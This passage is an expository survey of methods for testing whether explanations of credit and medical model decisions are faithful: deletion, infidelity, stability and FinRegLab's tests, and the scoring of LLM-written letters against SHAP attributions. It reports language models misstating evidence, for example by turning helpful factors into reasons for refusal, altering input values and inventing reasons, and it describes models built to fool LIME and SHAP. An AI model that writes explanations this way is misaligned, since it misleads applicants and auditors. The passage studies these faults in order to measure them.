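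They also proved that this happens in linear models, where each input has a fixed weight and the output is a weighted sum. If deleting an input means setting it to zero, the output changes by the input's weight times its value, and the best attribution ranks inputs by that product. If deleting means adding noise of similar size to every input, the best attribution ranks them by weight alone. A bank has the same choice. It can replace the applicant's debt with the average to compare her with a typical applicant, or with zero to compare her with someone who owes nothing.

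Insertion, the reverse of deletion, starts from a blank image and puts the most important pixels back first. Its rankings were more stable than deletion's, but for a bad reason, since it favours whichever method most quickly makes the image resemble the training data. Picard and colleagues found that 80% of the insertion score came while the image was still unlike anything the model had been trained on, whereas 80% of the deletion score came from fairly realistic images.

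None of the common baselines they tested both removed information and kept the images realistic. They instead compute an image that activates no features in the model's second-to-last layer and use it as the replacement. This improves the trade-off for image classifiers, but a loan model made of decision trees has no such layer. For text, Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025) say that deleting whole words gives inaccurate scores, so in *EvalxNLP* they use "soft" versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which partially disturb the words with a random mask.

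ROAR, which Shanklin and colleagues mention, removes the inputs and then retrains the model, so that data with missing information no longer differs from what the model was trained on. But the retrained model is not the one that refused the loan. For tabular data like the bank's, a more modest remedy is to take replacement values from real applicants who are otherwise similar and average the results. It also seems sensible to run the test twice, once with the replacement rule that SHAP used, to check whether the software computed the values properly, and once with a different rule, to see how far the result depends on the rule.

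### Infidelity

Deletion can confirm that debt matters most without confirming that 0.15 is the right number. Infidelity tests the numbers. Shanklin and colleagues give the formula, which comes from Yeh and colleagues:

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\bigl(\phi^{\top} I - [\,s(x) - s(x-I)\,]\bigr)^2\right]$$

Here $I$ is a randomly chosen change to the inputs, $\phi^{\top} I$ is the change in output that the attribution predicts, and the term in square brackets is the actual change in output. The test averages the squared difference between the two over many input changes, so a perfect score is zero. If each change replaces some inputs with their averages, the change predicted by SHAP is the sum of the replaced inputs' SHAP values.

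The choice of changes can decide the result. Suppose a rival attribution lists the effect of replacing each input on its own:

| Inputs replaced (invented case) | Actual fall in risk | Predicted by SHAP | Predicted by the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Missed payments | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Credit history | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| All three together | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

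The rival attribution has zero infidelity if the test replaces one input at a time, while SHAP's is above zero. If the test replaces all three inputs together, SHAP is exact and the rival attribution overshoots by 0.06.

Shanklin and colleagues prove more generally that, for any two of infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, there are cases in which the two measures rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They trace such conflicts to three choices built into every test: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which response from the model counts as support for the explanation, and how to combine the results. They argue that these choices must be justified by what the explanation claims and what it is for.

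That advice works well for explanations written for different audiences. The data scientist's version gives exact sizes, so infidelity is the natural test for its numbers. The applicant's letter states only that certain factors raised the risk, so it makes more sense to check each factor's direction and the comprehensiveness of the set. The bank should choose the tests before it sees the scores, for the same reason it should fix its standard before reading the letters.

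Some evaluations use a correlation instead. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) includes the faithfulness estimate, a score from −1 to 1 that compares attributions with the changes in output when inputs are altered. In the invented case, the score would exceed 0.999 if computed as an ordinary correlation over the five single replacements, even though the SHAP value of debt is a sixth smaller than the effect of removing it. Doubling every SHAP value would not change the score. A high correlation can therefore support a statement about the relative importance of inputs, but not the SHAP values themselves.

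### Stability under small changes

If two applicants differ by ten dollars in savings, one would expect their letters to give much the same reasons. Subhash and colleagues collect several measures of this. One of them, local stability, is

$$\max_{\|x'-x\| \le r} \frac{\|E(f,x') - E(f,x)\|}{\|x'-x\|}$$

where $E(f,x)$ is the explanation of model $f$ for input $x$, and $x'$ is any input within a small distance $r$ of it. The formula finds the neighbour for which the explanation changes most relative to the change in the input. A high value means an unstable explanation. Because the formula takes the worst case, a single odd neighbour can determine the score, and Subhash and colleagues describe an alternative that averages over neighbours. Another version uses percentage changes, so that a checker can compare methods whose numbers are on different scales.

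Stability alone is not evidence of faithfulness. Software that gave every applicant the same list of reasons would be perfectly stable, even if the reasons were wrong. And if a model's estimate jumps at the third missed payment, a faithful explanation has to jump there too. Subhash and colleagues therefore recommend making explanations as stable as they can be while remaining faithful. If an explanation varies more erratically than the model does, averaging the explanations of neighbouring inputs can make it both more stable and more faithful.

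Explanations can also change when a lender retrains its model. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) trains 100 models of credit card default that differ in their random starting point, and compares their SHAP values and ranks. Two of these models can have different explanations without the explainer being wrong, because the models may use the inputs differently.

### Models whose workings are known

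The tests so far use a model that nobody fully understands. A checker can also run the explanation software on a model whose workings are known. The invented loan model would work, since its SHAP values can be calculated by hand. If the software reported 0.10 for debt, it would be faulty or approximating badly.

*AGOP-IxG* (2026) applies the idea systematically to purpose-built synthetic data and real datasets, including one on credit. No attribution method performed best in all conditions. The paper recommends that software show users which method it uses and how faithful that method was when tested, rather than adopt one method by convention.

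A test can also work when all we know about the model is that it lacks a particular input. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) removes the most important input from models of diabetes, reoffending and German credit. The diabetes model no longer receives the patient's glucose level, so an explanation that gives glucose as the reason for a prediction must be wrong, however natural it sounds. A bank could train a version of its model without income and check whether the letters still mentioned "your income".

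A cruder test, by Adebayo and colleagues, replaces an image model's learned weights with random ones. An explanation that reflects what the model has learned should then change substantially. Subhash and colleagues report that many studies have found explanations that did not depend on the weights as they should.

These tests can reveal a bad method, but passing them doesn't prove that a method works on the bank's own model, which is probably more complicated than any model whose correct attributions are known.

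### FinRegLab's tests of tools for lenders

FinRegLab, an American non-profit research organisation, worked with two Stanford professors to test explanation tools on credit models. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023) reports the results. A first version appeared in April 2022, according to FinRegLab's *Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), so the tools are now several years old.

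The researchers trained models to predict credit card default on records from a national credit bureau covering 2009 to 2017. The models ranged from logistic regression, a fairly simple statistical method, to a neural network with hundreds of inputs. The researchers treated an applicant as refused if the predicted risk was above 10%. For 3,000 refused applicants, tools from five companies and four open-source implementations each identified four drivers of the refusal. US rules discourage listing more than four reasons in a refusal notice.

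Nobody knew which inputs had actually driven the refusals, so Blattner and Spiess compared the tools with one another and with inputs chosen at random. In their nearest neighbour test, they look for another real applicant who closely matches the refused one on the four named inputs. If those inputs drove the refusal, the model should refuse the neighbour too. In their perturbation test, they shift the four named inputs in a favourable direction and measure the change in predicted risk.

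| Source of the four drivers | Neighbours accepted, complex models | Neighbours accepted, logistic regression | Change in risk, complex models | Change in risk, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest positive values | 4% | 9% | −0.04 | −0.07 |
| LIME | 28% | 18% | +0.01 | −0.12 |
| Random choice | 33% | 27% | 0.00 | +0.01 |

On complex models, LIME did little better than chance, and shifting the drivers it identified slightly raised the risk on average. On logistic regression, it beat SHAP in the perturbation test, possibly because LIME approximates a model with a linear function and logistic regression is close to linear.

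How a tool used SHAP also mattered. The four best tools on complex models picked the inputs with the largest positive values, which pushed the risk up most. Other tools ranked inputs by size regardless of sign, and did worse. In the invented case, this ranking makes income the applicant's fourth driver, although its value of −0.05 means it lowered her risk. A tool that passed on this list as reasons for refusal would repeat the letter's mistake before a language model wrote the explanation.

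A tool can score well on the nearest neighbour test by naming an input that is merely correlated with the real driver, because people who match on one input usually match on others correlated with it. Blattner and Spiess therefore repeated the perturbation test with the inputs most closely correlated with the named ones. On complex models, perturbing the drivers named by tools that used positive SHAP values always lowered the risk by more than perturbing their correlates did. For LIME's drivers, this was true in 56% of comparisons.

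Even good drivers gave applicants little control over the result. On complex models, shifting the four drivers identified by the best tool brought only 15% of refused applicants below the threshold, because no four inputs out of hundreds carry much weight. The companies also proposed realistic changes to help applicants win approval within a year, but for complex models these were often not enough. This supports the bank's rule against promising that changing a factor will have any effect.

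The tools also identified different drivers for the same applicant. On complex models, two tools shared an average of 0.74 drivers out of four. Pairs that used positive SHAP values shared 1.79, and pairs that used LIME shared 0.31. After the researchers grouped similar inputs into 14 categories, such as loan balance or severe delinquency, the average for all pairs rose to 1.50. Some of this increase comes from accidental matches, which are more likely with broader categories, but two tools that select different measures of the same debt do not really contradict each other.

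The study had no known right answer to compare against, so it shows which tools did better but not whether any of them found the true reasons. The researchers also could not test how lenders turn drivers into the phrases that applicants read in refusal letters, because the data provider concealed the names of some inputs. Shanklin and colleagues come closer to that step with a case study of a US bank's proposed procedure for selecting reasons. They find that the rules and purposes of refusal notices justify some of the bank's choices but don't settle others.

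### Models built to mislead

A lender might also want its explanations to be wrong. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) cites 2020 work in which Slack and colleagues made LIME and SHAP produce arbitrary explanations. Subhash and colleagues describe another attack, in which Heo and colleagues adjusted an image classifier's weights so that its explanation for one class resembled the explanation for another.

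SHAP and LIME explain a model by testing it on altered inputs, which are often unrealistic. A dishonest developer can build a model that detects these inputs and treats them differently. For example, a bank's model could reject real applicants because of their postcode but score artificial-looking inputs on debt and income. SHAP and LIME would test it mostly on artificial inputs, so their explanations would cite debt and income. A deletion test that replaced features with average values would wrongly support those explanations, because its inputs would look artificial too.

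The framework's proposal is to measure robustness and fidelity on the same data and combine them into a single "Trust Score". But its fidelity measure also removes inputs, so a model of this kind could presumably pass it. The nearest neighbour test looks more promising because it uses only real applicants, so the model has no artificial inputs to detect. Applicants with the same debt and income but different postcodes would often get different decisions, and an auditor would see that something was missing from the explanation. The auditor would need the model the bank actually uses and real records to run through it.

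### One case, several attributions

If no method is best everywhere, software could choose one for each case. *ProfileXAI* (Corrales, Ferro Sánchez and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this. It runs SHAP, LIME and Anchor (a method that produces short rules) on each case and picks one according to preset measures. A language model then retrieves background from documents the developer supplied and writes for three kinds of reader: a machine learning engineer, an expert in the field and a non-technical user.

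Corrales and colleagues tested the methods on 100 cases from each of two medical datasets. Lower values are better in every column. Effective complexity is roughly the number of inputs needed to account for the output.

| Method | Infidelity, heart disease | Infidelity, thyroid cancer | Instability, heart disease | Instability, thyroid cancer | Effective complexity, heart disease | Effective complexity, thyroid cancer |
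|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.65 | 4.16 | 5.22 |
| SHAP | 0.36 | 0.23 | 1.76 | 1.97 | 8.57 | 7.56 |
| Anchor | not defined | not defined | 0.88 | 1.49 | 3.48 | 4.51 |

Corrales and colleagues conclude that LIME offers the best balance of fidelity and robustness. But the infidelity scores on the heart disease data are weak evidence of a difference, since both have standard deviations of about 0.4, and Anchor was the most stable method on the thyroid data. LIME also did badly on complex models in FinRegLab's results, which is another reason not to assume that a method that does well on one model will do well on another.

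The published figures describe each method separately and do not show whether choosing between them made the explanations more faithful. Infidelity cannot be used to choose among all three methods, because Anchor's rules have no numerical weights to test. Corrales and colleagues also did not check whether the texts matched the attributions. They had a language model simulate readers' satisfaction instead of asking human readers. The language model gave SHAP the highest ratings, even though SHAP's infidelity was worse than LIME's on both datasets.

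ProfileXAI chooses a method for each case, not for each reader, so all three readers of a case should get texts based on the same attribution. But two similar patients could get different explanations only because the system chose different methods for them.

Choosing a different attribution method for each reader would create a worse problem, though it is tempting because Anchor's rules are short and SHAP's values are detailed. Suppose the invented bank wrote the loan officer's note from SHAP and the applicant's letter from LIME, and LIME named debt and savings as counting against her. Each text could match its own attribution perfectly, but if the applicant phoned to ask what was wrong with her savings, the officer would see them listed as a point in her favour. Such conflicts would probably be common, since FinRegLab found an average overlap of 0.74 drivers out of four.

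The law does not necessarily prevent two departments of one bank from naming different factors for the same decision. Blattner and Spiess note that US guidance lets a lender identify the principal reasons by comparing an applicant with the average of all applicants or with those who only just passed, or by other methods that give substantially similar results. Each department could pick a different permitted comparison.

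The evidence record should contain a single attribution, with the method, baseline and model version used to produce it. If the bank runs a second method as a check, the result belongs in the data scientist's version of the explanation. If the two methods disagree about whether a factor helped or hurt the applicant, someone should review the case before the bank sends any letter.

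## Scoring a written explanation against the attribution

Once the evidence record contains a single attribution, a checker can compare a text with it claim by claim. The usual procedure goes back to *How good is my story?*, in which Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues looked for a way to score explanations written by language models without surveying readers. It has five steps:

1. Freeze the evidence record, so that nobody can adjust it after reading the text.
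2. Extract each claim about a factor: its name, the direction of its effect, its place in the order of importance and its input value.
3. Match the claims to the record.
4. Compute the scores.
5. Read the texts that scored badly and find out why.

The invented letter to the applicant reads, "Declined mainly because of your missed payments, your debts and your income." Steps 2 and 3 give this result:

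| Factor in the letter (invented) | Direction claimed | Place claimed | Value claimed | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | Raised the risk | 1st | None | Raised it by 0.12, 2nd |
| Debt | Raised the risk | 2nd | None | Raised it by 0.15, 1st |
| Income | Raised the risk | 3rd | None | Lowered it by 0.05, 4th |

The extractor has to interpret even a letter this short. The letter has no word for "raised", so the extractor infers the direction from "declined because of". The letter also lists three nouns without ranking them, so the extractor takes their order as the order of importance.

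The extractor should not see the attribution, or it may fill in the right answer where the text gives none. Van den Bulck and colleagues withhold it from the LLM that extracts their claims. They also chose an LLM from a company whose models had written none of the explanations, because LLMs tend to favour text from their own model family. Matching needs no judgement once the claims are in a fixed format, and *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) uses a simple program for it.

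### Extraction by fixed rules and by language models

A checker can extract claims with fixed rules, such as a list of names for each factor and a list of phrases for each direction. Rules always return the same result for the same text, need very little computing power, and make mistakes easy to trace. They suit the data scientist's version, which uses fixed names and plus and minus signs, and they also suit letters that a bank assembles from templates.

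Extraction rules work badly on free prose. A rule that looks for "debt" will miss "what you already owe", and one that looks for "count against you" will misread "your income did not count against you". If the bank adds a rule that "not" reverses the direction, that rule may misread "your income and savings counted in your favour, but not enough". A rule could also easily extract the wrong number from the loan letter by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which gives the applicant's 48 months and the approved applicants' average of 18 months in the same sentence. Van den Bulck and colleagues warn their extracting LLM about such averages in its instructions.

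An LLM handles paraphrase and negation better, but its mistakes are harder to predict. In a test by He and Martens, five LLMs extracted the claims from the same 100 explanations. Rank agreement ranged from 0.83 with Llama 3.3 70B to 0.92 with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. Sign agreement varied less, from 0.92 to 0.965, and value agreement hardly varied. With Llama, rank agreement also varied between 0.83 and 0.88 across runs, even at the setting that minimises random variation.

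Vague adverbs cause many of these mistakes. In one explanation of a football prediction, the team's share of possession "only slightly" improved its chances, while its shots on goal gave "a minor boost". The factors were in the right order, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported a ranking error. Another text, about a student, used the words "most critically" for the fourth and least important factor, which the extractor correctly flagged.

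He and Martens tried to reduce the mistakes by taking a majority vote among the five LLMs, which helped in most of their experiments. In the runs they examined by hand, the vote was still wrong for 18 texts, including four that all five LLMs got wrong. DeepSeek had extracted the claims correctly in 13 of the 18, so the other LLMs can outvote the best extractor even when it is right.

Some mistakes come from the LLM's instructions. The prompt that Van den Bulck and colleagues use lets the LLM leave an input value blank but requires a direction, 1 or −1, for each of the three main factors. Given the phrase "your income was considered", the LLM must infer a direction, and it will probably choose the one that common sense suggests. Allowing "not stated" as an answer would be better. The checker also needs a rule for vague phrases, written in advance. Under the bank's standard, "your income was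 a factor" in a refusal letter counts as a claim that income raised the risk, and a bare list of the data used counts as giving no direction.

### Measuring the extractor's own error

To find out how often the extractor is wrong, people have to label a sample of texts by hand and compare their labels with its output. They should label the texts before they see the output, since it is easy to agree with an answer they have already seen. The sample should include every audience version, because an extractor that does well on the data scientist's text may make more mistakes on the letters. The checker needs to learn from this comparison how often the extractor flags a faulty text and how often it flags a sound one.

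Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues estimated how often GPT-4o, used as an extractor, misses errors and raises false alarms. They first shuffled the SHAP values among the factors and had GPT-4o write 60 explanations from the false tables. As an extractor, it flagged all 60. Of 60 explanations written by team members, it flagged eight, seven of which contained real mistakes or ambiguous wording. The researchers assumed that the 52 unflagged explanations were correct, which gives one false alarm in 53 correct explanations.

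These results are encouraging, but the samples are small. An extractor that misses 5% of faulty texts would have about a one in twenty chance of catching 60 out of 60. Shuffling the table also tends to produce several errors in one text, while the letter to the applicant reverses only one direction, which is easier to miss. He and Martens cite this test as a reason not to look for faulty texts that their own extractors had passed, so their figures cover only one kind of extraction mistake.

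Van den Bulck and colleagues checked 100 extractions by hand, five for each combination of writing model and dataset, and found 94 fully correct. Three of the six errors involved input values. The other three were a wrong direction, a wrong choice of the three main factors and a missed probability. They also checked the extractions behind every significant difference they report between social groups.

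With the two error rates, a checker can correct the share of texts that appear faulty:

$$\text{true share of faulty texts} = \frac{q - b}{a - b}$$

Here $q$ is the share of all texts that the extractor flags, $a$ is the share of faulty texts it flags, and $b$ is the share of sound texts it flags. Suppose the invented bank's extractor flags 90% of faulty letters, 2% of sound ones and 6% overall. The true share of faulty letters is (0.06 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or about 4.5%. Out of 1,000 letters, the extractor flags 60, and about 19 of those are sound, so someone has to read the flagged letters before the bank rewrites them.

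### The scores

Let $T$ be the set of factors named in the text, $D$ the set of those given a direction, and $V$ the set of those given an input value. For each factor $j$, $s_j$ is the stated direction and $v_j$ is the stated value. A star marks the true direction or value from the record. The expression $\mathbf{1}[\dots]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

$$\text{sign agreement} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{j \in D} \mathbf{1}[s_j = s_j^*] \qquad \text{value agreement} = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{j \in V} \mathbf{1}[v_j = v_j^*]$$

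$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\sum_{j \in T} |\phi_j|}{\sum_{j \in F} |\phi_j|}$$

Coverage is the sum of the absolute SHAP values $|\phi_j|$ of the factors named in the text, divided by the same sum over all factors $F$. In the invented case, the sum over all factors is 0.41.

Rank agreement has two common forms. The exact form is the share of named factors whose place in the text matches their place in the record:

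$$\text{exact rank agreement} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{j \in R} \mathbf{1}[r_j = r_j^*]$$

where $R$ is the set of factors that the text ranks and $r_j$ is the stated rank of factor $j$. The pairwise form takes every pair of ranked factors and counts how many are in the right order.

The table shows scores for the letter and for this rewrite of it: "Your debts and missed payments counted most against you, and your short credit history added to this. Your income and savings counted in your favour, but not enough." The scoring assumes that each text mentions factors in order of importance.

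| Score (invented case) | Letter | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Sign agreement | 2 of 3 (67%) | 5 of 5 (100%) |
| Exact rank agreement | 0 of 3 (0%) | 5 of 5 (100%) |
| Pairs in the right order | 2 of 3 (67%) | 10 of 10 (100%) |
| Value agreement | No values given | No values given |
| Coverage | 0.32 of 0.41 (78%) | 0.41 of 0.41 (100%) |

The letter scores lowest on rank order, although its faults there are its mildest. It swaps debt and missed payments, and it omits the credit history, which moves income from fourth place to third. None of the three factors it lists is in the correct place, so the exact form scores the letter zero, even though two of the three pairs are in the right order. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues warn that one swap counts as two errors in this form, and suggest pairwise measures such as Kendall's tau as an alternative. The bank's standard doesn't require any order, so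 a low rank score would be no reason to withhold this letter.

The explanation's serious fault, wrongly presenting the applicant's income as counting against them, lowers sign agreement by only one point out of three. If the bank weighted each direction by the size of its SHAP value, sign agreement would rise to 84%, because income has the smallest effect of the three factors. The mistake also raises coverage, since the 78% includes income. Counting only the factors with the right direction reduces coverage to 0.27 of 0.41, or 66%.

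The rewrite's perfect rank scores are higher than its text justifies. It says that debts and missed payments counted most against the applicant, but not which of them counted more, and it doesn't compare income with savings. On a strict reading, it orders only two of the ten pairs, correctly placing debts and missed payments ahead of the credit history. An extractor that listed missed payments first would lower the exact score to 3 of 5 without any change in the text. None of the scores covers the closing words "but not enough", but the record supports them because income and savings lowered the risk by 0.08, the other three factors raised it by 0.33, and the bank refused the loan.

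### When the text leaves something out

There are three ways to treat a direction that the text doesn't state. The table applies each to the letter, the rewrite and a notice that reads only, "We used data on your income, savings, debts, missed payments and credit history."

| Missing directions (invented case) | Letter | Rewrite | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out of the count | 2 of 3 (67%) | 5 of 5 (100%) | No score |
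| Counted as correct | 4 of 5 (80%) | 5 of 5 (100%) | 5 of 5 (100%) |
| Counted as wrong | 2 of 5 (40%) | 5 of 5 (100%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |

The notice gets a score of 0%, a score of 100% or no score, depending on the treatment. Its coverage is 100% because it names every factor, but the applicant doesn't learn from it why the bank refused her.

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues leave missing items out of the count. In practice this affects input values, because they let the writing model decide which values to mention and don't want to force it to fill its sentences with numbers. In the scoring used by He and Martens, a missing value counts as correct, because "many absences" may serve a reader as well as the exact number. That rule would give both the letter and the rewrite full marks for value agreement, although neither contains a number. Van den Bulck and colleagues also leave missing items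 out, but they report omissions separately, as the share of the three main factors that a text mentions.

Restricting a score to the main factors can hide a serious error. Van den Bulck and colleagues compute sign agreement only for the three factors with the largest SHAP values, which in the invented case are debt, missed payments and credit history. The letter gives the right direction for the first two and omits the third, so its sign agreement would be 2 of 2. Its false claim about income would not affect that score, because income is fourth in the record. The letter would still score 0 of 3 for exact rank and mention only 2 of the 3 main factors, but neither result would show that the claim about income was false.

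The bank can avoid these problems by reporting counts. For the letter, it would report two directions right, one wrong and two missing, and name the factors. It should score every factor mentioned in the text, whatever its rank in the record.

In clinical work, *NEURON* (2026) also weights coverage by attribution, and reports a "SHAP-Mass coverage" of 0.942 for explanations by a language model. A bank should compare such a figure with its own standard, because a percentage doesn't show which factor is missing. A letter could reach 85% without mentioning the credit history, which the bank's standard requires.

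### How often language models get it wrong

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tested the procedure on three datasets: football matches, German loan applications and students' exam results. They trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on each dataset and selected 20 cases from it. Four LLMs and the researchers then wrote explanations of the 60 predictions, using the four factors with the largest SHAP values. GPT-4o extracted the claims. The ranges come from four repetitions.

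| Writer | Rank agreement | Sign agreement | Value agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.90–0.98 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.96–0.99 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.88–0.91 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.98 |
| Mistral Large | 0.84–0.87 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.98–0.99 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.82–0.83 | 0.96 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Researchers | 0.94–0.97 | 0.97–0.98 | 0.93–0.95 |

The LLMs got between 0% and 4% of directions wrong, about the same as the researchers. The researchers may have scored lower on values because their instructions were to avoid very exact numbers, and the score requires a match. With a short prompt that didn't explain what to pay attention to, rank agreement was 0.13 to 0.19 lower for every LLM.

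An average over claims can hide how many readers receive a faulty text. In He and Martens's 100 starting explanations, average agreement was 0.90 for rank, 0.96 for sign and 0.99 for value, but 31 of the texts contained at least one reported error. *Enhancing XAI Narratives through Multi-Narrative Refinement and Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports both the average share of factors that a text gets right and the share of texts that get every factor right. The second figure is closer to what an applicant cares about, since she receives only one letter. In the same paper, the writing model puts its explanation into a structured format that a program can score without a separate extractor, which removes one source of error. But a bank using the method would have to check that the prose sent to the applicant matched the structured fields.

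The low error rates for directions depend on the attribution agreeing with common sense. In a second experiment, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues reversed the order and the directions in the SHAP tables before giving them to the LLMs. If the LLMs had followed the tables as closely as before, about 4% of the directions in their texts would have matched the original ones, but 15% to 31% did. The LLMs had apparently "corrected" claims that sounded absurd, such as that scoring five goals hurts a team's chances. In the student data, this happened most with the number of classes a student had previously failed, where it is hard to see why more failures would help.

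Real attributions can be just as surprising. Van den Bulck and colleagues found the same behaviour without tampering with any table, when they had five LLMs each explain 400 unfavourable predictions about loans, promotions, school exams and law school admissions.

| Writer | Rank agreement | Sign agreement | Value agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.4% | 98.6% | 98.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 94.4% | 99.8% |
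| Mistral Large | 80.5% | 89.7% | 95.0% |
| Ministral 14B | 72.8% | 76.2% | 92.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 72.5% | 71.2% | 95.5% |

In 86% of the sign errors, the LLM presented a factor that had helped the person as a reason for the unfavourable decision, as the invented letter does with income. The two small models did this with more than half of the helpful factors, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did it with 3%. Some input values make this mistake easy. In the German loan data, a "critical" credit history and having no checking account both counted in the applicant's favour, and GPT-4o mini never described either correctly.

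Other errors arise because the LLM has to justify a decision that the listed factors don't support. In a third of the school cases, all three main factors had pushed towards passing. Two of the LLMs then presented strengths as risks, for example by telling students who had never failed a class about their past difficulties. GPT-4o mini also changed input values. It told some employees who had received outside job offers that they had received few, and then explained why that was a bad sign. A bank should expect the same problem with refusal letters, so its test cases should include surprising attributions and refusals where most factors were favourable.

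All three studies that use this extraction procedure come from the University of Antwerp and share an author, David Martens, so there is little independent evidence for the figures. Anyone can now repeat the procedure, however. The Python package *xains*, published on the software index PyPI, writes explanations from SHAP or LIME values and scores them for sign, value and rank, coverage and number of hallucinations. (He and Martens also use such scores to make a language model revise its drafts.)

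### What the scores cannot see

The example on the *xains* page concerns an invented loan applicant with a high ratio of debt to income. The generated text gets perfect scores, with no reported hallucinations, but it also tells the applicant that her debts use up a meaningful part of her earnings and weigh on her financial stability. The attributions contain only three factors and their effects, and nothing about stability. The same small LLM writes the text and extracts the claims, but a better extractor would not change the result, because the scores do not cover such statements.

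The loan letter by Claude Sonnet 4.6 also scores 100% for sign, rank and value. It explains that a low account balance points to a limited financial cushion and raised concerns about repayment. It ends by advising the applicant to ask for a loan closer to 18 months, perhaps for a smaller amount, and to build up the account balance. The prompt had asked for advice, but none of the scores measure whether the advice would work.

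Such problems can be usefully sorted with categories from research on text simplification, the rewriting of difficult texts in easier language. This research commonly divides factual errors into deletions, insertions and substitutions, and often grades them by how much they change the meaning. Omitting the credit history from the letter is a deletion, which coverage can detect. Saying that income raised the risk is a substitution, which sign agreement can detect. An invented reason is an insertion, which agreement scores miss unless it involves a factor or value that can be looked up. Deletions need a different standard here than in simplification, because it is acceptable for a letter to omit small factors.

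A checker can find insertions by crossing out every phrase that matches an entry in the record and examining what remains. Suppose the rewrite began, "Your debts and missed payments counted most against you, because people who overspend rarely change." Its scores would stay the same, but the clause about people who overspend would not be crossed out, and the bank would have to find support for it or delete it.

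Testing whether a leftover reason sounds sensible is no substitute. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried this with perplexity, a measure of how improbable a sentence is according to a language model:

$$\text{perplexity} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{N} p_i\right)^{-1/N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of words or word pieces in the sentence, and $p_i$ is the probability the model assigns to the $i$-th one given those before it. An absurd sentence should have a high perplexity. "Exercise is unhealthy" scores almost three times as high as "Exercise is healthy". When the researchers rewrote 47 reasons by hand to make them unreasonable, perplexity rose for 42 of them. But when LLMs wrote explanations from the reversed SHAP tables, the perplexity of their reasons fell for two of the four models and did not clearly change for the other two, probably because the LLMs found plausible arguments for false claims.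 He and Martens got similarly uninformative results and dropped the measure.

Comparing the whole text with one written by a person is no better a test of faithfulness. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues measured the similarity between each LLM's explanation and one the researchers wrote, on a scale where 1 means identical. Reversing the tables lowered the similarity by at most about 0.01, from around 0.92, because the texts still discussed the same subjects in much the same words. Even a perfect test of plausibility could not show whether the bank's model relied on a given reason.

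To check causal wording, the checker can look at whether each factor is described as affecting the model's estimate or the borrower's behaviour. A word search for "cause", "lead to" and "because people" will find many claims about behaviour, but a person still has to read the matches, since "because" also introduces the bank's reasons in a letter. Musicco and colleagues' system for medical predictions uses a reviewing LLM to check that a text describes the model's behaviour without presenting it as a diagnosis or a cause, and that it contains no advice on treatment or lifestyle.

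Advice is easier to test when it is about a specific change, such as an 18-month loan, because the bank can rerun the model with that change, as it did with the applicant's debt halved. If the result is still a refusal, the letter should not recommend the change as a way to get the loan. General advice, such as building up savings, is not specific enough to test this way, so the letter should not link it to approval.

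Misleading emphasis is the hardest to check, because every statement in the text may be true. A letter could give one clause to the applicant's debts and three warm sentences to her savings. Van den Bulck and colleagues measured tone by counting positive and negative words from a standard list and dividing the difference by the total, which gives a score between −1 and 1. The average was positive for all five LLMs, from 0.29 to 0.41, although every text explained a decision against the reader. The measure is crude because the word list comes from research on product reviews, and words like "risk" or "commitment" count even when they only name a factor or a prediction. A checker can still use it to find letters that sound much more hopeful or harsher than others about similar cases.

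True statements can also take up space needed for the explanation. In texts limited to 250 words, Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes assured law school applicants that their race and gender had played no role. Texts with this assurance mentioned 10.7% of the factors outside the top three, compared with 23.6% for texts without it. Scores for the top three factors would not reveal this loss. A checker could detect it by comparing the number of words about each factor with the attribution, and by separately marking any passage that isn't about a factor.

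## Comparing the versions written for different audiences

Agreement scores show whether one text matches the evidence record. A bank that writes several texts about each decision also needs to know whether they agree with one another, and whether one group of readers regularly gets the least faithful version. To find out, a checker keeps the record fixed, has every version written from it, scores each version the same way and compares the results case by case.

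The table compares the three original versions of the invented loan decision.

| Factor (invented case) | Data scientist's version | Loan officer's version | Applicant's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | Raised the risk | Raised the risk | Raised the risk |
| Missed payments | Raised the risk | Raised the risk | Raised the risk |
| Short credit history | Raised the risk | Raised the risk | Not mentioned |
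| Income | Lowered the risk | Lowered the risk | Raised the risk |
| Savings | Lowered the risk | Lowered the risk | Not mentioned |

The applicant's version contradicts the other two about income, so at least one version must be wrong. A reader could discover this by comparing the applicant's version with either of the others, without seeing the record. The versions don't contradict each other about credit history and savings, but only the applicant's version leaves out information about them.

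Agreement between versions is weaker evidence than disagreement. If one language model wrote all three texts and made the same mistake about income in each, the texts would agree but all be wrong, so a checker still has to compare each text with the record. Comparing the texts with each other is useful for claims that the record doesn't cover. Suppose the refusal was described as borderline in the officer's note but clear-cut in the applicant's letter. SHAP values wouldn't settle which description was right, but the bank should not tell the officer and the applicant different things.

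To measure a loss that falls on one audience, the checker can subtract scores within each case:

$$\text{loss}_a = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\bigl[m(t_{k,\text{ref}}) - m(t_{k,a})\bigr]$$

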